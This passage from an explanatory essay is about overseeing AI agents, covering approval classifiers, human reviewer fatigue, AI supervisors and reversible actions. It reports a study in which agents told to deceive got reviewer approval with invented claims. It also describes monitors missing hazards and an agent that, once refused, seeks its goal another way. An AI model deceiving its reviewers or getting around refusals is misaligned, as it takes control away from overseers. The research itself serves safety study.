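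The classifier did worse on the real cases when Anthropic let it read the agent's messages and command results. Anthropic suspects that a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence, so the source of the added information seems to matter as well as the amount. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code now checks the project directly and shows the classifier the result. This is a form of re-validation, because the check is fresh and doesn't depend on the agent's account.

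The classifier can also lose information it once had. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared repository. But it finds this instruction by rereading the conversation, so the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends that users who need a guarantee set a fixed rule.

Auto mode would probably have blocked the database deletion at first, because its default rules block the deletion of a stored resource that Claude didn't create and the user didn't name, and this user had asked only for lower storage costs. Claude might then have asked the user for approval at 09:02, giving the same information as before. If the user had answered "Yes, delete archive-2" at 10:30, the classifier would probably have treated this as consent and let the deletion run. It would have missed the service that connected at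 10:10 unless someone had added a check for connected services.

A quick review also doesn't make an outdated proposal current. Fortune (2026) describes research from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, on agents that reason for too long without checking their environment. Their assumptions drift from the real state of the system, and they then issue commands based on them. A reviewer can't tell that this has happened if it sees the command but not when the agent last checked the system.

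### When the agent argues its case

An AI reviewer that reads the agent's explanations can believe false ones. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one agent seek approval from a reviewer agent for a proposal that the reviewer had grounds to reject. The reviewer checked the proposal against documents such as a data protection or code review policy. In some runs, the researchers told the agent seeking approval to use deception.

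Across three kinds of review, this instruction raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points. Part of the increase may be because the deceptive agents could keep trying after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

Within the deception runs, reviewers approved 43% of proposals when the agent made a false claim and 27% when it didn't. This comparison is observational, so the runs with false claims may have differed in other ways. The gap also depended heavily on the task:

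| Type of review | Approved with a false claim | Approved without one |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 48% | 16% |
| Code | 48% | 44% |

The small gap in code review doesn't mean that reviewers there recognized the agent's claims as unreliable. Most approvals without a recorded false claim rested partly on statements the agent couldn't have known were true, such as those about which traffic would reach the software. The documents neither confirmed nor contradicted these statements, so the researchers didn't count them as false, but the reviewers repeated them as fact.

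Reviewers handled threats much better. When they refused after a threat, they usually pointed it out and said it had no bearing on the decision. None gave a threat as a reason for approving. So a reviewer can resist open pressure and still accept an invented fact.

These agents were following instructions to deceive, so the results don't measure how often ordinary agents mislead reviewers. Auto mode's classifier wouldn't read the sentence "I have made a backup", so the sentence couldn't mislead it, but the classifier would also lack information about whether a backup exists.

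### Supervisors that can send the agent back to look

Besides approving or refusing an action, a reviewer can replace it with another. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested AI supervisors that could do this for agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, where the agents issued refunds, sent emails and corrected stock records. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw everything the agent had done so far, including the results of its tool calls. It could then let the action go ahead or replace it, but could make only one replacement per run.

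The supervisors watched 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. To measure an intervention's effect, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention, replaced the agent's action and let the agent continue. They did this five times and compared the success rate with that of five continuations from the agent's original action.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Increase in success on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs |
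|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run but prevented fewer than half of the failures. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing a run when it saw the whole record and knew the run had failed. Those repairs raised the success rate by 45.2 points, about 14.5 more than its live supervision did. In live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. Of the four models tested in both roles, only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a clear gap, so the result doesn't establish a general rule, but it is a reason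 to be wary of choosing a supervisor by its explanations.

Some failures happened because the agent had never looked at the decisive fact. In 17 of the 33 failures on tasks with images, the agent hadn't opened any of the images. Two models that can't process images raised the success rate on these tasks by about 40 percentage points when they reviewed the complete records. Canale and Soulis think this is because a good correction often only had to make the agent open an image. A reviewer can therefore help without knowing the missing fact, if it notices that nobody has checked and can order the check. An approval prompt that offers only "Yes" and "No" gives the reviewer no way to order one.

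The study didn't compare AI supervisors with people. The shop's records changed only when the agent changed them, so no colleague could connect a service while an action was waiting. All the agents were small models making unintentional mistakes, and 71% of the runs were heading for failure, probably far more than in ordinary use. False alarms did almost no harm in this simulation, but they could do more elsewhere.

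### What should people still approve?

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign approval around the overseer. They extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They suggest that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, or answer a question such as what assumption their approval depends on. Employers would provide breaks, rotate tasks and ensure that overseers don't benefit from approving. They also support automated checks for matters that need no human judgement.

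The testers' catch rate fell over a session, which fits Mitchell and colleagues' concern about fatigue. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so breaks and rotation alone probably wouldn't be enough. Asking about assumptions might help more in the database case, since someone who has to write "nothing uses this database" may decide to check. Mitchell and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and some of their evidence for declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

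They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether overseers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. An employer could then learn whether its approvals prevent any harm. Planted errors would also make bad requests less rare, which gives people more reason to keep reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

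Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He would keep human approval only for cases that absolutely need it. According to the French technology site Clubic, Amazon uses two layers of automated rules instead. Fixed rules forbid actions such as deleting whole servers, and rules generated for each task limit what the agent may do.

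Brandwine also says that an agent told to upgrade a database may treat deleting it as a valid step. If it is refused without explanation, it tries to reach the same goal another way, but it does better when told that the action would affect a live system. The same presumably applies when a person refuses, so an overseer who clicks "No" should give a reason.

The testers' results support Brandwine's view of repeated approvals, though he gives no figures and Amazon sells a product that enforces such rules. Rules avoid the problem of fatigue, but they miss any hazard they don't cover, like the five that got past the stated conditions in the database experiments. They also need re-validation to catch a service that connects after the agent's check.

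Amazon has also added human review where it thought it was needed. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how Amazon lost orders in an incident traced to advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company then required more reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI. This doesn't contradict Brandwine, because reviewing a finished change is different from approving several actions a minute. A senior engineer may also know that a wiki page is out of date, which a model can't detect from the page alone. But Amazon's decision to add the reviews doesn't show that they work.

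Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when auto mode is available. But testers in its own experiment caught only 5% of what the classifier missed, so there is little reason to expect much from a quick look. The advice makes more sense for someone who reviews few actions, takes time over each and knows things the classifier has no access to, such as a colleague's plan to use the database.

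Sending people only the actions that the classifier blocks would give them more reason to pay attention. At the example rates, about two-thirds of those actions would be harmful, compared with one in 100 of all proposals. But people wouldn't see the harmful actions that the classifier allows. They could review the allowed actions too, though only about one in 900 of those would be harmful.

### Making actions reversible

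A mistaken approval does less damage if someone can undo the action. Auto mode already relies on this when it lets agents edit project files without review. In the database case, the harness could take the database offline and keep it for 30 days instead of deleting it. The new service would fail at 10:30, the colleague would probably notice soon, and someone could reconnect the database. Neither the overseer nor the classifier would have needed to know about the service beforehand.

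Suppose this cuts the average loss per harmful action from 50 to 2. Approving everything is then worth 0.97 per proposal instead of 0.49. A perfect reviewer of irreversible actions would achieve 0.99, so in this example a reliable way to undo mistakes is worth almost as much as perfect review.

The waiting period works only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the database held the only backup of another system, people might not miss it until that system failed, perhaps after the 30 days had passed. The company also keeps paying for storage it wanted to free up. The agent must not be able to end the waiting period itself. Undoing an action can cause damage too, because restoring an old copy of a file erases whatever people have added since. Nobody can undo sending an email or leaking a password, so a person or an automated reviewer still has to judge such actions before they run.
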